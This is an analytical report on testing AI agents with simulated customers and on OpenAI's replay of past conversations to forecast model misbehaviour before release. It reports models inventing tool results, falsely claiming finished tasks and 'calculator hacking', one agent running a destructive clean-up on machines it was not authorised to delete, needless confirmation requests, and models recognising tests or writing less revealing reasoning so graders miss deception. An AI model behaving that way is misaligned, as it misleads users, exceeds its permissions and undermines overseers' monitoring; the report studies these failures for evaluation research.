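The simulated customer cost 23 cents per shop task, so tasks could be repeated cheaply, with different wording each time. GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task all eight times in eight attempts averaged less than 25%.

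Yao and colleagues acknowledged that the simulated customer made mistakes, such as accepting a lamp without checking its features, but argued that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge. This defence works only if the simulated customer makes roughly the same mistakes as people. *UserProxyBench* reports that the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs on this family of tasks.

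### People in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 adults in the United States, recruited online. They kept the same 165 tasks, database check and agent, GPT-5.2. Participants read a task and chatted with the agent as the customer in that task. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

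The comparison uses four behavioural measures, each made up of several items that a program can count:

| Measure | Examples of what it counts |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Length of messages, polite words, dashes |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message, share of all words in the first two messages |
| Clarification | Signs of doubt or certainty, questions to the agent |
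| Reaction to errors | Emotional or accusing words, switches to a different request |

For each item, Zhou and colleagues calculate a Dice score from the simulator's figure M and the people's figure H:

2 × (the smaller of M and H) ÷ (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so the score is

2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 = 47.6

An item scores 100 if the figures for people and the simulator are equal. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 6.7. A measure's score is the average of its items' scores. The formula doesn't account for how common a behaviour is, so a simulator that never asks the agent to clarify scores 0 on that item whether people ask in 1% of their messages or in half.

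The combined index averages the four measures with two further comparisons. One is how closely the agent's success rates match at each level of task difficulty, and the other is how closely the ratings in a survey after the conversation match. The column for people shows how well the groups of participants agreed with one another:

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 (best simulator) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
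| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Combined index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

Style accounts for about 7 of the nearly 17 points between people and the best simulator. Some style items, such as the number of dashes, probably make little difference to an agent, so the index alone doesn't show how misleading a test with that simulator would be.

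### What the simulated customers did differently

In one shop task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and a postcode. When the agent asked which order it was, the participant wrote "I am not sure". The participant sent eight messages in total. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order and the refund method together, thanked the agent and finished in three messages.

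Other simulators also supplied details faster than people, and an agent that receives everything at once doesn't have to work out what is missing. UserLM-8b, a small model trained to imitate users, put 4.8 identifiers, such as email addresses and order numbers, into each message, compared with 2.6 for people.

The simulators were also more cooperative than people when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking, and the participant replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one anyway. Across all tasks, GPT-4o switched to a different request or approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These percentages cover every message, not just those after an error, so the individual conversations are better evidence of how customers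 react to mistakes.

People sounded unsure in 7.3% of their messages, compared with 3.0% for UserLM-8b and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Much of the uncertainty in GPT-4o's messages was theatrical. In one task with clear instructions, it wrote about whether it was "cursed with bad luck today". By contrast, the person returning the air purifier didn't know which order to name, so the agent had to deal with real uncertainty.

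Newer simulators do push back, though not always when people would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations with ChatGPT in which the chatbot had clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user believed. Simulators then wrote the user's next message. The table shows how often that message disputed the chatbot's reply:

| Who wrote the message | After the chatbot disagreed | After the chatbot agreed |
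|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (about 200 conversations) | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 200 conversations) | 13.5% | 7.1% |

GPT-6 Luna mostly disputed statements that another model judged incorrect, whoever had made them. One real user believed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the belief, but Luna, playing that user, refuted it. A simulator like this is a poor choice for testing sycophancy, because the test needs a user who keeps insisting on the wrong answer to see whether the chatbot gives in.

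### An easier customer

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when the customers were people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and completed 77.8% with the most favourable one. That is 222 failures per thousand tasks instead of 364, so a developer who relied on that simulator would miss about two-fifths of the failures.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulators' behaviour, which they call an "easy mode". This is plausible, but they did not vary one behaviour at a time to see which ones matter. Some of the difference could come from the participants. Someone acting out a stranger's problem may forget a requirement or mistype an order number, and the database check counts the result as the agent's failure. The four simulators that developers had trained specially to imitate people also gave success rates below 63.6%.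 Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following the instructions, so a lower success rate does not by itself show that a simulated customer is more realistic.

The database check is also a questionable measure of success. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The check can't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal, and it allows only one right outcome. Using a simulator's ratings does not solve this. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were on average 1.11 points higher than the participants' ratings, on a three-step scale.

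An earlier study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found that success rates with simulated customers were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in four countries, with GPT-4o as the agent. With US participants, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five with a simulated customer, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five times. Chance explains part of the second result, since an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes, but it explains the first less easily.

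Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal that gap. The success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. With the same agent on all 115 shop tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

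### More capable models and specially trained ones

More capable models were not consistently better at simulating customers in Zhou and colleagues' study. OpenAI's models did improve, with the index rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7, while Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3 Haiku. One likely reason is that developers train these models to be clear, complete and polite, qualities that are useful in an assistant but unusual in a customer with a missing parcel.

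Telling the model to behave more like a person had mixed results. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But its expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

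Training on human conversations looks more promising. In *TRACER* (2026), judges who saw a real and a simulated dialogue side by side identified the simulated one over 98% of the time when the simulator was a general-purpose model. They were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, when it was a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that its 9-billion-parameter simulator scored 94.0 for similarity to human conversations on another benchmark, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

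A simulator that sounds human can still be a bad tester, for example if it accepts broken work. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing measures could detect such faults. They sabotaged a simulator in ten ways, such as telling it to approve faulty work, favour one agent or pursue a different goal. The measures they adapted from the study with 451 people detected none of the ten faults, and those from three other studies detected five or six. Their own set detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence because they designed both the faults and the measures. The sessions also involved building things like web apps, not customer service. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a simulator by a similarity score alone.

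### Behaviour that simulators rarely produce

A Dice score compares averages, and very different groups can have the same average. If 15% of messages are polite, every customer may be polite occasionally, or a few may always be polite. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares how whole populations of users behave.

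Mehri and colleagues took real conversations about coding and writing, extracted each user's goal, and gave it to 24 simulators. A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, real or simulated, under six headings, including how users make requests, respond to answers and supply background. Another model turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and a standard algorithm grouped the descriptions into 500 clusters. To check that the clusters were meaningful, they showed sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, to 15 people, who picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

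If P is a cluster's share of the real conversations and Q its share of the simulated ones, the score for missed behaviour is the sum over all clusters of

P × log(P ÷ Q)

A cluster adds most to the sum when many people behave that way and few simulated users do. Swapping P and Q gives a score for invented behaviour, which simulators show and people rarely do. Both scores are zero if the two populations match:

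| Compared with real users | Missed, coding | Invented, coding | Missed, writing | Invented, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.482 | 0.489 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.584 | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.642 |

The scores are not percentages, so they don't show what share of real behaviour is missing. They are best compared with the first row, which is a second sample of real users. Even the best simulators missed far more than that sample did. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

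When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users on coding tasks, it left out behaviour such as terse messages and blunt commands, and invented behaviour such as greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks. It did reproduce users who reject a solution or ask for another, so its failings as a simulated customer may depend on the task.

Mixing simulators helps a little if they behave differently. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the missed-behaviour score from 0.260 to 0.236 on coding and from 0.482 to 0.462 on writing. Combining Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behave alike, gave a worse score than Gemma alone. Many of the simulators resembled one another more than any of them resembled people, so getting the same result with three of them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

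A simulator that never behaves the way a tenth of real users do leaves the same gap in testing as an operational profile that omits a tenth of use. If the agent fails all of those users, no number of successful simulated conversations will reveal it.

### Screening changes at Nubank

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses simulated customers to decide which changes are worth testing on real ones. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe the procedure for an agent that handles problems with bank cards. The team states what a change should improve and what result would count as success, then runs the current and new versions with the same simulator. If the new version meets the criterion, it becomes eligible for a live A/B test. The simulator also generates the responses of the bank's systems, so no simulated conversation involves a real account.

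Alcobaça and colleagues don't claim that the simulated customers are realistic in every respect. The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, while real customers wrote 19. But a simulator that makes every version look too good can still show which of two versions is better, as long as it inflates both results equally. It can't do this reliably when the versions differ in how they treat customers the simulator can't imitate. If one version asks for a missing order number and the other guesses, a simulated customer who always supplies the number will make them look the same.

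To check the rankings, the team compared simulated and real results for four versions it had already released. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random ordering of four versions gets both ends right one time in twelve. A simpler simulator, which the team built only by giving a language model instructions, ranked the best version last.

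The live results are stronger. The team tried 29 configurations of cheaper, openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, a number that would have been impractical with real customers. The chosen model failed to look up necessary information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model in use, so the team revised the model's instructions before testing it live. In the live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

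That shows that the screen let through at least one very good candidate, but not how many good ones it rejected, because those never reached a live test. Two co-authors work for Guardrails AI, which sells the simulator. Still, Nubank's use of simulation is easier to defend than a published success rate, because results from real customers decide whether a candidate gets a full release.

### Paid participants with assigned problems

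The 451 people in the study were only playing customers. They had not lost a parcel or missed a flight, and they earned the same whether or not the agent helped. Real customers may be angrier, more persistent or quicker to give up. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which a participant seemed to play the role badly. When they checked the model against 51 conversations that one of them had judged, it had rejected 6 of the 40 judged good. If it tended to reject unusual but genuine behaviour, the study underestimates the gap between simulated and real customers.

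Most participants were also native English speakers. Each task had only three human conversations, so the results are better evidence about averages than about any single task.

The benchmark also has known errors. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% GPT-4o passed, because in some of them the right response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. These errors affect the success rates more than the comparison between people and simulators, because the tasks and the check were the same for both.

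*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes Sierra's newer benchmark, which still scores agents with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues don't object to that in principle. They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A company that already has users can also replay their real conversations, in which nobody was playing a role.

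## OpenAI's replay of past conversations before a release

OpenAI replays real conversations to forecast how an unreleased ChatGPT model will behave. It takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to predict how common they will be after release, and can check the prediction once the model is in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this method, called deployment simulation, on OpenAI's own releases. Unlike a simulated customer, the users are real, but they never see the new reply and so can't react to it.

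### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a tenant asked the old model for a letter to her landlord, received a draft, and then wrote that the rent was 940, not 490. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to and including that correction, which is called the conversation prefix. It discards the old model's reply to the correction and everything after it.

| Step | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|
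| Sample | Draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and keeps the prefix that ends with each one |
| Regenerate | Has the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use |
| Audit | Runs an automated search of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet |
| Estimate | Adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind, and counts how often each occurs |
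| Compare | After the release, applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model |

Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades only the final reply, so the old model's earlier replies in the conversation don't count against the new model.

Because OpenAI samples individual user messages rather than whole conversations, a conversation with 100 user messages is 100 times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. The sample therefore includes long conversations, which most safety tests leave out, in proportion to the number of messages users send in them.

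### Sample size and auditing

Williams and colleagues argue that replay largely turns coverage into two simpler problems, sample size and auditing. OpenAI has to replay enough conversations for a failure to occur, and someone or something has to detect it.

The argument is good because replay does not depend on a list of factors, scenarios or operations, which is where the other methods tend to go wrong. Past conversations contain whatever users did, whether or not anyone thought to list it. If 1% of users of the bill-splitting app clear the list and then tap "split", about 1% of replayed sessions will include that sequence.

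Extra coverage then takes computing time instead of staff time, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out. A failure that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies needs about 8,500 replays for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, by the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound. One that occurs once in 200,000 replies needs about 600,000. OpenAI says it could not measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages in these experiments, so those need other methods.

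Auditing is harder to improve by spending more. The evidence that it works comes mainly from one GPT-5.1 behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed this before the release. However, OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit, and they concede that the behaviour was relatively common.

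OpenAI also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and almost certainly at least ten times. But the conclusion assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs ten or more times, and OpenAI did not measure whether it does.

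OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an experiment with a different monitor, one that watches coding agents and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI removed the descriptions of known kinds of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions one at a time, to test how it would rate each kind if it were new. Of the incidents it had originally rated 3, the monitor still rated 95% at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read incidents rated 3 or 4, so the monitor could flag a serious new failure in the sample without a person ever seeing it.

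### Forecasts fixed before the outcomes

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

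Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts and the tests for judging them on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. This protects the new forecasts from hindsight, although it is not quite the same as forecasting before a release.

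OpenAI compared replay with two alternatives. The first is its existing evaluation, which uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations where earlier models did badly. Failures are far more common on these prompts than in real use, as with debug testing of ordinary software. GPT-5.4 broke the harassment rules on 21% of the difficult prompts and in 0.06% of replies to users. The second alternative is to assume, without any testing, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

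### Which way the rates moved

Nine categories of forbidden content have difficult prompts, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

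The difficult prompts did somewhat better than chance, despite their score of 54%. Three of their six misses concern extremism, where the old and new models both passed every prompt. Williams and colleagues count such a tie as wrong, which is reasonable because a tie gives no warning, but it is a different error from predicting a change in the wrong direction. Without extremism, replay would score 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10.

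Some of replay's correct predictions are also based on very few cases. It predicted that extremist content would increase with GPT-5.4, and it did, but the simulated rate rose only from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, or one more reply in 200,000.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives 92% as the share of all error trends that the simulation predicted correctly, but that figure covers only the large changes. Across all 27 comparisons, replay predicted 20 correctly, or 74%, and the difficult prompts predicted 16. It makes sense to look at large changes separately, because small ones are harder to predict and matter less, but a developer doesn't know before a release which changes will be large.

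In the rates that Williams and colleagues published, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of them, and by at least 1.5-fold in seven. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a large predicted drop is not enough to conclude that a problem has eased. For GPT-5.2, replay predicted that harmful replies about self-harm would drop from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, but in real use they went from 5.5 to 5.0.

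### How often each failure occurred

Predicting a rate is harder than predicting a direction. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The column for GPT-5.2 is also the forecast of anyone who assumes that nothing changes:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
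| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay did best on false reports about tools (first row), which more than tripled. Its forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Its worst forecast, in the last row, was 21 times too low. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance, a failure that OpenAI has worked on since 2025, rose to two and a half times their previous rate, and replay did not forecast any increase.

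To compare the methods over all categories, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a forecast gives a failure the probability p, and the failure then occurs in K of N replies, the score is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Replay had a better (lower) score than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well about two times in three. The score gives most weight to common failures, and the two largest differences nearly cancelled out because replay was much better on tool results and worse by a similar amount on untrue facts. Leaving out calculator hacking would not have made replay's average better than that of the no-change assumption.

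Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. This is weaker support for replay than it seems, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those categories, and nobody could have identified them in advance.

OpenAI's announcement gives the median error over all the releases as 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5-fold both for replay and for the assumption of no change. Most rates did not change much between these models. Replay is more useful for flagging the few that changed a lot, which the assumption of no change can never do.

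Replay gave better estimates than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, and its average score was also better (p = 0.047). The researchers do not consider this result confirmed, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. Replay's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13) with the forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made before the release. The difficult prompts were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers converted scores on hard cases into rates in real use with a line fitted to only three earlier models.

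### Changed users or an unfaithful copy

A forecast can miss because people write different things to the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. The users' messages then come from the right period, so any remaining difference from real use is due to the replay itself:

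actual rate ÷ forecast = (actual rate ÷ rate in GPT-5.4's own conversations, replayed) × (rate in GPT-5.4's own conversations, replayed ÷ forecast)

The first factor on the right measures how faithful the replay is, and the second measures how much the conversations changed. With a perfectly faithful replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so imperfect replay must account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking.

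This is mostly good news for the method, because OpenAI can fix its own software more easily than it can stop its users from changing. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. But this also means that a reply can depend on technical details that don't appear in the conversation, so using real messages isn't enough to make a test realistic.

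Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to get variety, but now think the most recent weeks might have been better. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week during a single model's lifetime than it did between one model and the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this weekly variation.

OpenAI has continued to use replay since then, but it has not checked all of its newer forecasts. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software since making them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task and no calculator hacking. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was again 1.5-fold. A developer that wants its forecasts checked would have to keep the old replay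 software running until it has the results.

### Replaying work that uses tools

Replay is harder when the model takes actions as well as writing replies. A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands that read or change files, and by the time of the replay those files have changed or disappeared. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

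Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator makes up a plausible response. They gave the simulator the original conversation with its real tool responses, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. It can run some commands on the copy of the code instead of making up a response.

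OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by its employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given two endings to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all of them, where guessing would give 50%.

The improvement is impressive, but it shows only that one judge could not tell the difference, and the researchers had refined the simulator against that type of judge over eight rounds. In the later test for GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol itself was the judge and picked the simulated ending over the real one 42% of the time. GPT-5.4's replay of its own coding tasks is more reassuring, because the model misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use.

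The replay for GPT-5.6 Sol indicated that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, those a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also monitored employees' real use and found an increase of similar size. In one incident, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. The agreement between replay and real use is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an early version of Sol.

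OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that in a replay of more than 54,000 such tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, which OpenAI's graders have relied on to recognise deception. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the graders no longer see, and the flags alone can't show how much.

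### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would with users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. After GPT-6 Astra was released, the AI publication Transformer quoted the outside evaluator Apollo as saying that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

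Replayed conversations should be hard to recognise as tests, since real people wrote them for their own purposes. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about who might be checking the work and how.

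| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
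| MonorepoBench (private programming tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The model usually recognised tests by their form, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

When asked, the model identified nearly every AIME problem as a test, but it reasoned about oversight while solving only 1.46% of them, and the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on whether it is a test. The tests for scheming are more worrying because they test honesty, and the model often thought about being tested while taking them.

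The table omits a comparison with OpenAI's difficult prompts, which also come from real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that such evaluations don't have this problem, so replay has an advantage here over invented tests but not over every existing test. The check also used GPT-5.2 to replay GPT-5.2's own conversations, so it doesn't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies in a conversation.

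Replay even scored slightly lower than real use on all three measures. A commenter on a forum post about the paper, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, offers an explanation. Models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and these events seem to happen more often in real use than in a replay without simulated tools.

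### Public conversations for outside auditors

Because only OpenAI has ChatGPT's logs, Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators had offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Williams's team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

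The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent logs. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, but not good enough to choose between two models with similar rates of misbehavior.

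Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five OpenAI models. When GPT-5.1 answered WildChat messages, its calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the people who wrote the messages had never used that model. An outside auditor could therefore have found the behaviour without private data. But the errors ranged widely, up to about 11-fold in either direction for 95% of the forecasts.

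Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the deception categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a grader can't tell from the answer alone whether the model left out a doubt.

WildChat is weakest on work with tools. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors for the six categories closest to such work at about 37 times those for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their 3.6-fold average for all the deception categories, which include those six, so they presumably calculated it differently. Larger errors for tool work are plausible, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

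Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their logs with one another. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high or because both rankings mainly reflect how good each model is in general. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, and the second judge they tried was also from OpenAI.

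An auditor who wants to forecast a release still needs access to the model beforehand. Sheahan and Carroll could measure the errors in estimates based on WildChat only because they had OpenAI's real rates to compare with. The errors might be larger for another company's models, because WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT.

### What past conversations leave out

Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, and all use through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. They also excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the main study. For technical reasons, the sample omits conversations with attached files, such as a tenant's lease. It also omits people who have refused to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and anyone using Temporary Chat. People may well choose those settings for their most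 sensitive questions.

The researchers applied these exclusions to both the forecasts and the outcomes, so comparing the two can't show how the model behaved in the excluded conversations. If GPT-5.4 behaved much worse with attached files, every forecast in the study could still have been right.

The same is true of the grading. A grader that misses a failure before the release will miss it afterwards too, and the forecast will look accurate. A grader can also report failures that didn't happen. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations before replaying them made the grader overcount false statements by GPT-5.5. None of the 20 categories is sycophancy, although one covers replies that reinforce delusional beliefs. If OpenAI had replayed conversations before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the new replies would have contained the flattery, but it would have counted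 only if someone had written a grader for it or the audit had found it.

Each replay ends after one reply, so it leaves out the user's reaction. If the new model flatters the tenant, the replay doesn't show whether she would have sent an angrier letter or come back for more praise. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That may hold for the average rate of a failure but not for harm that builds up over many turns, since the earlier replies in a long prefix all come from the old model. OpenAI also searches real conversations for users whose mood worsens, as a sign that the model may have done something wrong, but a replay can't show how a user's mood changes after the new reply.

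Old conversations also lack the uses that a new ability creates. Users won't ask a chatbot to spend a week negotiating with a landlord until one can do it. Between the GPT-5 models, changes in what users wrote caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold, but Williams and colleagues caution that this is not evidence about a model that can do something quite new. For example, the long-running model whose internal use OpenAI paused in 2026 misbehaved on tasks of a length that would have been rare in logs from models that worked for minutes. A developer has to collect the first such tasks during a staged release and can replay them only when testing the next model.

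## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test set

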